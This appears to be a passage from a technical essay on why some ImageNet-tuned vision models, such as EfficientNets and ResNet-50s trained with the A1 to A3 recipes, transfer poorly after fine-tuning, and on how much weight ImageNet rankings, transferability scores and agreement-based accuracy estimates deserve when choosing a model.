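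Adding layers improved transfer much more than most of these recipes did. The original ResNet-152 scores 2.2 points higher than the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With one fixed fine-tuning setting, it also scored 6.4 points higher on the art in PACS, 4.9 on OfficeHome and 2.9 on DomainNet, but no higher on the photographs in VLCS. The A1 recipe raises a ResNet-50's ImageNet score by more than the extra layers do, but it brings no comparable gain on the new tasks.

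Naganuma and colleagues again give only plots, and their word "often" allows for exceptions. On ImageNet-A and the other shifted versions of ImageNet, the unmodified A1 to A3 networks followed the general trend, as the unmodified EfficientNets did. This is hard to reconcile with Hesse and colleagues' finding that the A1 to A3 recipes greatly reduce the share of accuracy that models keep on drawings and stylised images. Both teams used ImageNet-R, so the drop Hesse and colleagues saw probably comes from their other test sets or from a difference in how the teams ran the models.

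### What could be wrong with A1 to A3?

Naganuma and colleagues suspect that the cause is the sigmoid loss, the optimiser (which they describe as Adam) or both. They present this as a guess, because the recipes change many things at once and the experiment did not separate their effects.

Augmentation is a less likely cause, because ResNet-50s trained with RandAugment or AugMix in the same study did better on the held-out domains than the original. The sigmoid loss increases class separation, but it is unlikely to be enough on its own, because sigmoid networks did as well as softmax ones when Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned them. However, that test involved no distribution shift and did not combine the loss with Mixup and CutMix. An Adam-type optimiser is not always harmful either, since the ConvNeXts were also trained on ImageNet with one and did very well after fine-tuning.

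Existing models could help test this guess. Wightman and colleagues also describe recipe C, which uses SGD and softmax, and recipe D, which uses a variant of Adam and the sigmoid loss. Both include RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix. Naganuma and colleagues list ResNet-50s trained with each, all between 80.9% and 81.0% on ImageNet. If D did clearly worse than C after fine-tuning, the loss or the optimiser would be a much more likely cause of poor transfer, although the two recipes also differ in batch size and training length.

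The length of fine-tuning may also matter. In their study of 16 networks, Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 5.1 million images, counting repeats, which is 32 times the 160,000 that Naganuma and colleagues used. If a recipe mainly harms the last layers, short fine-tuning may leave more of the harm in place. Fine-tuning the A2 and v2 networks for longer would show whether the gap between them closes.

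### A transformer trained for flatness

The same study contains a similar case with a different architecture. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method intended to improve generalisation by finding weights in a "flat" region, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights.

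A ViT-base vision transformer trained with sharpness-aware minimisation scores 80.2% on ImageNet, while one trained with AugReg, a combination of augmentation and regularisation, scores 79.2%. Naganuma and colleagues found that the sharpness-aware model did worse on the held-out domains than its counterpart trained with an ordinary optimiser, and they describe it as overfitted to ImageNet. AugReg improved accuracy on those domains. The sharpness-aware result comes from a single pretrained model, so it is weak evidence about the method in general.

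## Why would EfficientNets fall short after fine-tuning?

Like the A1 to A3 ResNets, EfficientNets have an elaborate training recipe, but their design also came from an automated search. Naganuma and colleagues suspect that this search is why EfficientNets fall below the trend. The recipe and the small number of parameters are at least as plausible an explanation, and the way the models were fine-tuned may have contributed.

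### How the search produced B0

Tan and Le modelled their search on an earlier one for networks small enough to run on phones, described in *MnasNet* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). In that search, a small neural network called the controller proposed about 8,000 designs. The search trained each design for only five passes through the data, calculated a reward from its accuracy and speed, and adjusted the controller to make designs with high rewards more likely.

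The controller sets a few properties of each block of layers, such as the type of convolution, the filter size, and the number and width of the layers. There are about 10¹³ possible designs, but they are all fairly similar. For example, widths can differ by at most 25% from those of MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network.

Tan and Le used the same set of possible designs but measured cost by computation instead of speed. Their search maximised

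accuracy × (F / T)^(−0.07),

where F is the number of multiply-add operations per image and T is a target of 400 million. Doubling the computation multiplies the second factor by 0.953, so it pays off only if accuracy rises by about 5% of its value. A design with 60% accuracy at 400 million operations gets 0.600. One with twice the computation gets only 0.591 if its accuracy is 62%, but 0.610 if its accuracy is 64%.

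The MnasNet search scored designs on 50,000 images held out from the training set, not on the official validation images. Tan and Le do not say which images they used to find B0, but they followed the same approach, so they probably also used held-out training images. They later held out 25,000 training images to decide when to stop training the finished models. Using held-out training images helps explain why the models scored no lower on the test set, whose labels are secret, than on the validation set. The search could still have favoured designs that suit ImageNet's kind of pictures and categories, because the held-out images share both.

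### From B0 to B7

Tan and Le searched only once, at the smallest size, because searching among large networks would have cost too much. They then enlarged B0 with a rule they call compound scaling:

depth = α^φ, width = β^φ, resolution = γ^φ, with α·β²·γ² ≈ 2.

These are multiples of B0's depth, width and image resolution, and φ sets the size of the new network. Width and resolution are squared in the constraint because doubling either one quadruples the computation, while doubling the depth only doubles it. Increasing φ by one therefore roughly doubles the computation.

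A small grid search gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15. At φ = 7, the rule gives a network that is 3.6 times as deep and 1.9 times as wide as B0, takes images 2.7 times as wide, and needs about 96 times the computation. B7 comes close, with 95 times B0's computation and images 600 pixels wide instead of 224.

Scaling depth, width and resolution together worked better than scaling only one of them. With about 1.8 billion operations, the version of B0 scaled in all three reached 81.1% on ImageNet, while the versions scaled in only one reached about 79%. The same rule also improved ResNet-50 and two MobileNets, so it does not depend on B0's design. But if B0 has a weakness on other tasks, all the larger EfficientNets probably have it too.

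### How RegNets differ

To find the rules behind the RegNets, Radosavovic and colleagues began with about 10¹⁸ possible designs, drew 500 at random, trained each for ten passes through ImageNet, and examined the whole distribution of errors. They then added a restriction, such as requiring later stages to be at least as wide as earlier ones, drew 500 designs that met it, and checked that the errors had not become worse. In the final family, the width of block j follows a straight line,

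width = w₀ + wₐ·j,

rounded so that neighbouring blocks share a width. This left about 300 million designs. For each level of computation, Radosavovic and colleagues drew 25 of them and published the best.

Naganuma and colleagues suggest that RegNets avoid overfitting because their design method optimises general principles rather than individual components. But the RegNet and EfficientNet methods differ less than this implies. Radosavovic and colleagues also selected designs entirely on ImageNet, using the official validation images throughout. They checked that their restrictions still helped with larger networks, longer training and other kinds of blocks, but not with other datasets. The clearest difference is the amount of selection, since picking the best of 25 random designs leaves much less room for specialisation than steering a search through thousands.

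### Did the search fit the design to ImageNet?

If the search had tailored EfficientNets to ImageNet, they should do unusually well there compared with other networks trained the same way. Radosavovic and colleagues tested this by retraining EfficientNets with their own basic recipe of 100 passes over the training data, with weight decay as the only regularisation. The table compares EfficientNets with RegNets that need about the same computation. The original-recipe figures are the ones Radosavovic and colleagues quote, which are slightly lower than Tan and Le's.

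| EfficientNet | ImageNet accuracy, original recipe | Basic recipe | RegNet with similar computation, basic recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 76.3% | 75.1% | 74.1% |
| B1 | 78.8% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| B2 | 79.8% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| B3 | 81.1% | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| B4 | 82.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% |
| B5 | 83.3% | 78.5% | 79.9% |

With the same recipe, B0 beats its RegNet by only one point, and B3 to B5 score lower than theirs. (B5's score may be a little low because it was trained with batches of 64 images, against 512 for the RegNet.) So the search gave the larger EfficientNets no ImageNet advantage over RegNets that could fail to transfer. This is the best evidence against the search explanation, but it isn't conclusive. The search scored designs only on ImageNet accuracy and computation, so it could have picked one that is unexceptional on ImageNet and still has weaknesses elsewhere. The random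 networks that Tuggener and colleagues trained show that such weaknesses are possible.

The retrained networks also show no sign of adaptive overfitting. On ImageNet-V2, the six EfficientNets lost 10.0 to 12.3 points and the six RegNets lost 11.2 to 12.4.

Other networks found by architecture search have often worked well on data not used in the search. The search for NASNet used CIFAR-10, yet the network reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet. One MnasNet design did about as well in object detection as a standard detector that needs 42 times as much computation. EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV3, also designed partly by search, kept their ImageNet ranks when Salaudeen and Hardt trained them on ImageNot.

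Tan and Le's own transfer results are more mixed. They fine-tuned EfficientNets on eight datasets and compared the results with the best from publicly available models. The table adds each model's ImageNet accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Best public model | Its accuracy | EfficientNet | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NASNet-A (82.7%) | 98.0% | B0 (77.1%) | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | NASNet-A (82.7%) | 87.5% | B0 (77.1%) | 88.1% |
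| Birds | Inception v4 (80.0%) | 81.8% | B5 (83.6%) | 82.0% |
| Cars | Inception v4 (80.0%) | 93.4% | B3 (81.6%) | 93.6% |
| Flowers | Inception v4 (80.0%) | 98.5% | B5 (83.6%) | 98.5% |
| Aircraft | Inception v4 (80.0%) | 90.9% | B3 (81.6%) | 90.7% |
| Pets | ResNet-152 (77.8%) | 94.5% | B4 (82.9%) | 94.8% |
| Food | Inception v4 (80.0%) | 90.8% | B4 (82.9%) | 91.5% |

These results show, as Tan and Le intended, that EfficientNets match other models with far fewer parameters. But on the last six datasets, the EfficientNet scored 1.6 to 5.1 points higher than its competitor on ImageNet and at most 0.7 points higher on the new task. We would expect this if EfficientNets fall below the trend even without a distribution shift. The evidence is weak because several scores are close to the maximum, and Tan and Le seem to have picked the EfficientNet size for each dataset to match the competitor's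 accuracy. On the two CIFAR datasets, B0 did slightly better than NASNet-A despite a much lower ImageNet score. This is evidence against a weakness specific to EfficientNets, but not against one shared by searched networks in general, since NASNet-A is also a searched network.

### Fewer parameters for the same accuracy

EfficientNets reach a given ImageNet accuracy with unusually few parameters. Naganuma and colleagues found that error on the held-out domain falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. If size helps transfer in a way that ImageNet accuracy does not capture, EfficientNets' small size alone would put them below the trend.

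Results for two vision transformers in the same study suggest that size does have such an effect. ViT-small and ViT-base, both trained with AugReg, score 78.9% and 79.2% on ImageNet, but ViT-small has 22 million parameters and ViT-base has 87 million. After fine-tuning with one fixed setting, ViT-base scored 2.1 points higher on the art in PACS, 6.0 higher on OfficeHome and 5.1 higher on DomainNet, with no difference on VLCS. The 0.3-point difference on ImageNet is far too small to predict these gains.

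The next table lists EfficientNets alongside other models with similar ImageNet accuracy, using figures from Naganuma and colleagues' list. Parameter counts, in millions, are in brackets.

| EfficientNet | RegNet | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| B0: 76.5% (5.3) | Y-800MF: 76.3% (6.3) | ResNet-50: 76.1% (25.6) |
| B1: 78.6% (7.8) | Y-3.2GF: 78.9% (19.4) | ResNet-152: 78.3% (60.2) |
| B2: 79.6% (9.1) | Y-6.4GF: 79.7% (30.6) | ResNet-50 with RandAugment: 79.8% (25.6) |
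| B3: 80.9% (12.2) | Y-32GF: 80.8% (145.1) | ResNet-50 v2: 80.9% (25.6) |
| B5: 83.2% (30.4) | None as accurate | ConvNeXt-tiny: 82.7% (28.6) |

ResNet-50 has almost five times as many parameters as B0, a larger ratio than between the two transformers. So if B0 does several points worse than ResNet-50, size alone could explain the difference.

The smallest RegNets are a problem for this explanation. RegNet-Y 800MF is nearly as small as B0 and has almost the same ImageNet accuracy, yet Naganuma and colleagues report that RegNets do not fall below the trend. But that finding covers 12 RegNets together, and only four of them have fewer than 7 million parameters. Those four could be a point or two below the trend without changing the overall impression. Comparing B0 directly with RegNet-Y 800MF after the same fine-tuning would be a better test.

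B5 and ConvNeXt-tiny are also about equal in size and ImageNet accuracy. Naganuma and colleagues found that ConvNeXts generally do better on the held-out domains than EfficientNets with a similar number of parameters. Size cannot explain that difference, but the two families also differ in their building blocks, training recipe and image resolution. The VGG networks, with more than 130 million parameters each, are an exception to the rule that larger models do better.

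If size is the main cause, the shortfall should grow from B0 to B3. A RegNet with accuracy similar to B0's has about as many parameters as B0, but one with accuracy similar to B3's has 12 times as many as B3.

### An elaborate recipe compared with a basic one

The original recipe raises B5's ImageNet accuracy by 4.8 points over the basic one. It raises B0's by 1.2 points, or 1.9 according to another table in the same paper. The RegNets in Naganuma and colleagues' list score within about 0.2 points of the basic-recipe figures that Radosavovic and colleagues report, so they were almost certainly trained with the basic recipe. Comparing EfficientNets with RegNets therefore also means comparing an elaborate recipe with a basic one.

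Accuracy gains from a training recipe do not always transfer, as the A1 recipe for ResNet-50 showed. If the EfficientNet recipe works similarly, B5 would transfer like a model with about 79% ImageNet accuracy and fall well below the trend for models at 83%, whatever its architecture.

The training recipe could still explain the shortfall, even though EfficientNets fell below the trend with several kinds of augmentation. AutoAugment adds only 0.3 to 0.8 points to the ImageNet accuracy of the EfficientNets in the list, so most of the gain over the basic recipe must come from something else. Tan and Le also used the RMSProp optimiser, stochastic depth, and dropout that increased from 0.2 for B0 to 0.5 for B7, and the comparisons between kinds of augmentation do not test these.

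Dropout alone is probably not the cause, because Kornblith and colleagues found that it did little harm when they fine-tuned the whole network. Elaborate training recipes are not always harmful either, since the v2 ResNets transferred better than the originals. If the recipe does explain the shortfall, some specific ingredient or combination must be responsible. The same applies to the A1 to A3 ResNets.

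### Could the fine-tuning have held EfficientNets back?

Naganuma and colleagues fine-tuned with small batches of 32 images, which can cause trouble for batch normalisation. It normally standardises each channel (one of a layer's output maps) using the mean and variance of the current batch, and these estimates are noisy when the batch has few images. Depthwise convolutions, which EfficientNets use heavily, might make this worse because they filter each channel separately. In an ordinary layer with 100 channels and 3×3 filters, each output sums 900 products from all the channels. In a depthwise layer, it sums only nine products from a single channel, so the other channels can't dilute an odd value.

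Batch size may affect accuracy on PACS. In *Batch Normalization Embeddings for Deep Domain Generalization* (2020), accuracy was 2.9 points higher with batches of 64 than with 16. But that paper's method uses batch statistics to represent each domain, so it depends on them more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

Noisy statistics are also unlikely in Naganuma and colleagues' experiment. They followed the protocol of DomainBed, a collection of tests from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). The protocol freezes all batch-normalisation layers before fine-tuning, so the network keeps the averages it learned on ImageNet, whatever the batch size. *Model Ratatouille* (2022) uses the same combination of frozen layers and batches of 32. Freezing could itself hurt accuracy if the ImageNet averages fit sketches or clip art badly, possibly more so with depthwise layers.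 This is speculation, however. ConvNeXts also use depthwise convolutions and transfer well, although they use a different kind of normalisation.

The optimiser is not an obvious cause either. Naganuma and colleagues tried both SGD and RMSProp on EfficientNets, and SGD worked better. Weight decay is a more plausible cause. The weakest they tried was 0.0001, ten times the value Tan and Le used for pretraining. This was usually the best setting or close to it, and among the values tested, weaker decay improved accuracy on the held-out domains of PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. Values below 0.0001 might have helped, possibly more for EfficientNets than for other models. However, the fine-tuning and pretraining values are not strictly comparable, because weight decay has different effects under SGD and RMSProp.

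The short training could have contributed to a shortfall on DomainNet, but probably not on PACS, where the models went through the data many times.

Image resolution could matter for the larger EfficientNets. Touvron and colleagues list training images 224 pixels wide for B0, 300 for B3 and 456 for B5. DomainBed's standard model is a ResNet-50, which usually takes images 224 pixels wide. If Naganuma and colleagues used that size for every model, B5 received about a quarter of the pixels it was designed for, while its ImageNet score came from full-size images. Higher resolution contributes to the larger EfficientNets' accuracy. In Tan and Le's experiments, doubling the width and height of B0's images raised its ImageNet accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1%. Using 224 pixels would not put RegNets at a disadvantage, because Radosavovic and colleagues trained them at that size. Resolution also cannot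 explain a shortfall in B0, which was trained at 224 pixels too.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A good experiment would train three kinds of small network from random weights on ImageNet: B0, a few dozen random designs from B0's search space, and RegNets of similar size and computation. It would train each network separately with the basic recipe and the EfficientNet recipe, using images 224 pixels wide. It would also include some larger RegNets, stopped early so that their ImageNet accuracy matches that of the small ones. The researchers would then fine-tune every network several times with the same tuning budget and measure accuracy on both familiar and held-out domains. They would fit the trend line to the small RegNets trained with the basic recipe.

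| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Architecture search | B0 is further below the line than the random designs, with both recipes |
| Building blocks | B0 and the random designs are both below the line, with both recipes |
| Training recipe | All the small networks fall below the line with the EfficientNet recipe |
| Size | The larger RegNets are above the line despite equal ImageNet accuracy |
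| Fine-tuning procedure | B0's shortfall shrinks with longer training, weaker weight decay or unfrozen normalisation |

More than one of these results could occur, since the causes can act together. Testing the effect of resolution would also require fine-tuning B3 and B5 at both 224 pixels and their original training resolution.

A first step that takes less compute would be to fine-tune the EfficientNets that Radosavovic and colleagues trained with the basic recipe. If these models were on the trend line at their lower ImageNet scores while the ordinary EfficientNets were below it, the recipe would be the most likely cause. If they were also below it, the architecture, the size or the fine-tuning would be a more likely cause.

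## How far should an ImageNet ranking guide the choice of a model?

An ImageNet ranking is a good way to discard weak models and draw up a shortlist, even for a task on which it predicts performance only moderately well. But it is a poor guide to choosing among the best few, which users can usually do better by testing those models on their own task.

### How often the higher-ranked model is worse

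Kendall's τ is a rank correlation that converts directly into an error rate. Take every possible pair of models and check whether the same one is ahead on both tests. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, define τ as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If there are no ties, the two shares add up to 1, so

chance that the higher-ranked model is worse = (1 − τ)/2.

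With a τ of 0.5, for example, a user who always picks the model with the higher ImageNet score will be wrong for a quarter of the pairs.

Many of the studies in this field report Spearman's ρ instead, which is usually larger than τ for the same data. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about how the accuracies vary. If they follow a joint normal distribution with Pearson correlation r, then

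r = 2 sin(πρ/6) and τ = (2/π) arcsin(r).

On BioBench, a set of nine ecology tasks, Stevens reports a ρ of 0.55 across all 46 models and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet. Stevens concludes that, of two models, the one with the higher ImageNet accuracy does worse on BioBench 22% and 30% of the time, respectively. These figures come from (1 − ρ)/2, which is correct for Kendall's τ, but the paper identifies its ρ as Spearman's. If the scores are jointly normal, the error rates are 31% and 36%.

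The error rates are therefore probably higher than Stevens states, but they are uncertain. Converting the published 95% intervals in the same way gives 27% to 35% for all models and 27% to 45% for the strong ones. Real accuracies are not exactly normally distributed, so counting the pairs directly would be better than either calculation.

### Why the ranking is less reliable near the top

Suppose each extra point on ImageNet adds one point on a new task, on average, and models scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. If ImageNet accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 points in a mixed pool of models, its correlation with accuracy on the new task is 6/√(6² + 3²), or 0.89. If the user considers only strong models, whose ImageNet accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the correlation falls to 0.45.

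| Pool and task | Correlation | Chance of picking the worse of two models | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.89 | 15% | 0.4 points |
| Strong models only | 0.45 | 35% | 1.0 points |
| Strong models, on a task where accuracy varies a tenth as much | 0.45 | 35% | 0.1 points |

An extra ImageNet point predicts the same gain in both rows. The correlation is lower in the second row only because the models' ImageNet scores are closer together.

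The last column shows the average accuracy lost per choice, with a correct choice counted as zero. In this model, the average loss is (s − p)/√π, where s is the standard deviation of accuracy on the new task and p is the part of it that the line predicts. The user is wrong equally often in the second and third rows, but the average mistake loses ten times as much accuracy in the second. The loss is a better guide than the error rate to whether more testing is worthwhile. On Fang and colleagues' cassava leaves, for example, ten extra ImageNet points corresponded to only 0.2 points more accuracy, so a user could reasonably choose a smaller or faster model.

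Of the 11 models whose BioBench results Stevens lists task by task, SigLIP 2 has both the highest ImageNet accuracy and the highest average score on the nine ecology tasks. A user who wanted one model for all nine could therefore have chosen it by ImageNet accuracy. But on individual tasks, SigLIP 2 is an average of 4.2 points behind the best of the 11, with no gap for mammal behaviour and a 12-point gap for fungi.

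### Does a one-point lead mean anything?

According to Ozbulak and colleagues, researchers proposed more than a hundred self-supervised training methods within about two years, and most of the recent ones improved ImageNet accuracy by only about one point. The published rankings of the twelve ResNet-50s in their study let us count how often ImageNet accuracy ranks two of them in the wrong order.

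| Test set | Pairs in the wrong order, all twelve | Pairs in the wrong order, top seven | Average loss, top seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 11% | 19% | 0.03 points |
| ImageNet-R | 27% | 57% | 1.0 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 26% | 57% | 1.3 points |

On ImageNet-V2, the pairs of models that the ImageNet ranking puts in the wrong order differ by at most 0.6 points, so the mistakes hardly matter. On the art and sketch sets, choosing among the top seven models by ImageNet score is no better than choosing at random. This is mostly because MoCo has a large lead on these two sets over DINO and SwAV, the top two models on ImageNet.

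A method designed to improve on another may bring no gain. VicReg's developers presented it as an improvement on Barlow Twins, but in this study both scored 73.2% on ImageNet and were within half a point of each other on every other test.

### Fine-tuning a shortlist

An ImageNet ranking can still produce a good shortlist when it can't reliably identify the single best model. For example, a user with twenty strong models like those in the second row of the first table, where the correlation is 0.45, can use the ranking to choose some of them, fine-tune those on the new task, and keep the best.

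| Models fine-tuned | Expected accuracy, compared with the average of the twenty |
|---|---|
| The one with the highest ImageNet score | +2.8 points |
| The top three on ImageNet | +4.8 points |
| The top five on ImageNet | +5.4 points |
| Five chosen at random | +3.9 points |
| All twenty | +6.3 points |

Testing five models instead of one achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement, with a quarter of the testing needed for all twenty. Choosing the five by ImageNet score is clearly better than choosing them at random. The shortlist should include a model from a different family, or one pretrained on pictures from the user's own field, because five variants of one network may share the same weakness.

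The table assumes that the user can measure each model's accuracy exactly, which would take a very large test set. Suppose two fine-tuned models differ in accuracy by two points, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of images. With 500 labelled test images, the better model will score higher about 92% of the time. If the true difference is one point, this falls to 76%. A few hundred images are therefore enough to avoid a bad choice but not to find the best model. Testing can be quick if the model stays fixed. Stevens says in one place that running a large vision transformer through all of BioBench on one graphics processor takes about one hour, and in another that it takes six.

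The labelled images should come from wherever the user will deploy the model. For Miller and colleagues' tissue slides, two hundred varied images from the new hospital would have been enough to tell the best models from those that performed at chance. If no such images exist, the next best option is to choose by accuracy on held-out images from the fine-tuning source. Naganuma and colleagues found that this selects nearly optimal models as long as that accuracy is high enough, but it will mislead when models that score higher on the held-out images do worse in deployment.

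### Transferability scores

Fine-tuning even a shortlist of models can take a lot of computation, so researchers have developed scores meant to predict the results beforehand. The user runs each pretrained model on the labelled target images without further training, records its features, and calculates how well those features fit the labels. LogME, for example, estimates how probable the labels are under a simple model built on the features, averaged over that model's possible weights.

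Singh and colleagues tested six of these scores on a common benchmark with 11 pretrained networks and six target datasets, including aircraft, pets and food. They used a weighted Kendall's τ, which gives more weight to pairs involving the best models, so the (1 − τ)/2 formula does not apply directly. LogME did best of the six, with an average of 0.57. A fixed list that required no calculation, ignored the target dataset and mostly put larger networks first reached 0.91. The list had some advantage, because Singh and colleagues wrote it to exploit the fact that the same few networks usually do best on this benchmark.

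The scores did even worse at choosing between networks of similar size, which is where users most need help. When Singh and colleagues kept only one network per family, no score exceeded 0.6 on four of the six datasets. Score differences are also hard to interpret. On the pets dataset, a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy difference of 0.5 or 2.5 points.

*Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) notes that most of these scores assume pretraining on a large dataset like ImageNet and fine-tuning of all weights, which is no longer always the case. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) introduces a newer score, InsightRank, and tests it on medical scans. For classification and regression tasks, InsightRank ranked the models better than older scores did, but its top-three shortlists left out the best model. That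 may matter little if a shortlisted model performs nearly as well, but for now these scores are better for narrowing a long list of models than for replacing fine-tuning.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Sometimes a user has plenty of images from the new setting but no labels for them. Two models' agreement, the share of images on which they give the same answer, can still be measured. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes how to use this. When models' ID and OOD accuracies fall on a line on probit axes, the agreements between pairs of models usually fall on a line with the same slope a and intercept b:

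Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b

The user needs at least three models. The user first measures how often each pair agrees on familiar and on new images, which gives a and b, and then puts each model's ID accuracy into the first equation. For example, if one pair agrees on 90% of familiar images and 81% of new ones, and another pair on 80% and 67%, the line through these two points predicts that a model with 85% ID accuracy will get about 74% on the new images.

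In this simple form, the method cannot improve the ranking. If the slope is positive, the model with the highest ID accuracy also gets the highest estimate. What the user learns is roughly how much accuracy will fall and, if the agreements do not form a line, that the ID ranking may be untrustworthy. (A refinement, ALine-D, also uses each pair's distance from the line, so it can change the order.)

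The models' mistakes must also differ enough. Lightly fine-tuned copies of one large pretrained model tend to agree even when they are wrong, which makes the estimates too optimistic. Starting each copy's final layer from different random weights largely solved this. For CLIP models tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimates were off by 15% of the true accuracy on average, compared with about 36% when the copies differed only in the order or selection of their training images.

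*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting OOD accuracy without OOD labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. The table gives Spearman's ρ between predicted and actual accuracy for three of the better methods. The confidence method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it on ID images equals ID accuracy. The share above the same threshold on the new images is the predicted OOD accuracy. The label method compares the model's predicted labels with the mix of labels in the original data.

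| Shifted test | Agreement | Confidence (ATC) | Labels (COTT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ObjectNet | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| OfficeHome | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Camera traps | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | −0.64 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds | 0.47 | 0.22 | −0.88 |
| Chest X-rays (ill women) | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.85 |

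Agreement had a ρ above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets. Its ρ of 1.00 on ImageNet-V2 is little help to someone choosing a model, because ordinary ImageNet accuracy already ranks models almost perfectly there. The OfficeHome figure is also less impressive than it looks, because Yu and colleagues' 30 models for each test setting are five copies each of six combinations of architecture and pretraining, so a method can score well by separating the six groups.

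The methods fail mostly where a user would need them most, on medical images and on groups for which a spurious feature misleads the model. Yu and colleagues suggest that models are confidently wrong about such groups. Users can at least partly avoid the failure on Camelyon17, because neither the accuracies nor the agreements form a line there, and anyone who checked would know not to rely on the estimates. No method worked on every dataset, and a user without labels can't be sure which one to trust.

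### Large models, large datasets and generic training

Naganuma and colleagues advise users to choose pretrained models that are large, were pretrained on large datasets, and were trained generically rather than to maximise ImageNet accuracy for a specific architecture. They support this by comparing two ways to improve on an ordinary ResNet-50 under distribution shift. One keeps the network and uses the best of the specialised fine-tuning algorithms that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had tested. The other keeps ordinary fine-tuning and switches to the best pretrained model.

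| Held-out domain | ResNet-50, ordinary fine-tuning | ResNet-50, best algorithm | Best model, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.1% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| OfficeHome | 62.7% | 64.7% | 87.4% |
| DomainNet | 58.4% | 59.5% | 77.8% |
| VLCS | 76.4% | 77.5% | 82.2% |

On OfficeHome, the specialised algorithm adds two points, and the better model adds almost 23 more, cutting the errors by nearly two thirds. The ResNet-50 results come from the earlier study, so the tuning was not identical, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

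The best models were vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The one that did best on three of the datasets has about twelve times as many parameters as a ResNet-50. Because size, pretraining data and architecture all vary together, the comparison does not show how much each contributes. It is strong evidence for spending effort on the choice of model before trying specialised algorithms, if the user has the compute to run a much larger network.

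The third piece of advice is harder to follow because a user cannot easily tell which training is generic. EfficientNets and the A1 to A3 ResNets fit the warning, but PyTorch's developers also tuned the v2 ResNets for ImageNet, and those transferred better than the originals. It therefore makes more sense to test a model with a suspicious training recipe than to exclude it.

Naganuma and colleagues left out models pretrained on billions of web images because those collections might contain their test pictures, which would spoil the experiment. This precaution matters less to users than to researchers, because a user benefits if a model was pretrained on many pictures like the ones it will classify. The user only has to make sure that the images used for the final test were not in the training data.

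### Rankings that use more than ImageNet accuracy

A broader set of tests can reveal weaknesses that ImageNet accuracy doesn't show, but someone has to decide how to combine the results. Ozbulak and colleagues tried two ways of averaging their models' scores on the ImageNet variants. When they weighted each test by its number of images, MoCo came first and OBoW seventh. When they used the geometric mean, OBoW came first, largely because it scored 3.3% on ImageNet-A and MoCo scored 1.8%. Both scores are very low, but the geometric mean depends on the ratio between scores, and OBoW's was almost twice MoCo's.

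Hesse and colleagues ranked their 326 models on nine measures, including accuracy, robustness, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), balance between categories and number of parameters. Their QUBA score is a weighted mean of the results, each expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below the average model. By default, accuracy has one sixth of the weight. The top model was EVA02-B/14, a vision transformer, and all of the top five were trained with self-supervised or semi-supervised learning. ResNet-50, still one of the most popular models, came 214th, and the standard ViT-B/16 came 124th.

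The top five models stayed fairly similar when Hesse and colleagues doubled the weight of most of the measures, one at a time, but they have different strengths. Hiera-B-Plus, in second place, treats the categories much more evenly than EVA02 but has over three times its calibration error. A model with a low overall rank can still suit a particular purpose. CLIP came 243rd, mainly because of poor calibration and its 427 million parameters, yet it kept more of its accuracy on drawings and stylised images than any of the top five.

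An EfficientNet-B6 trained with Noisy Student came fifth. Hesse and colleagues did not fine-tune the models for a new task, so this result does not contradict the EfficientNets' shortfall when fine-tuned for new tasks. Someone who plans to fine-tune the B6 should first compare it with other models.

The weights in such a score should reflect how serious each kind of mistake is for the user. Freiesleben and Zezulka require this before any decision is based on a benchmark score, along with fairness across subgroups and no harmful wider effects. For example, the model with the best average score over all patients could do badly on the group most likely to be ill.

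Recent benchmarks often rank models by fine-tuning them on many target tasks. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) uses ten datasets with few labelled examples each. A vision transformer pretrained with MAE, a self-supervised method, averages 77.4% across them, against 68.9% for a ResNet-50. It leads by 13.4 points on plant diseases but by 0.6 on aircraft, which is well within the margin of error. In the 2026 comparison of models for medical scans, none of the 23 candidates was among the top three on all 14 tasks. These rankings are closer than ImageNet accuracy to what users need, but the model with the best average over relevant tasks may not be the best for a particular one.

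Language models raise the same problem. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open-weight language models on four well-known benchmarks of common-sense reasoning, revised versions of these, and eight other tasks that require similar reasoning. The benchmarks predicted some tasks well, and one had a rank correlation of 0.88 with a test of reasoning about false beliefs. But on average, a model's rank differed by six places between a benchmark and one of the other tasks, not much less than the 7.7 expected if the two rankings were unrelated. Revising the benchmarks to remove flawed questions did not make them better predictors. Some of the eight tasks have fewer than 100 questions, so part of the difference in rank is probably noise. The models are also older than today's best.
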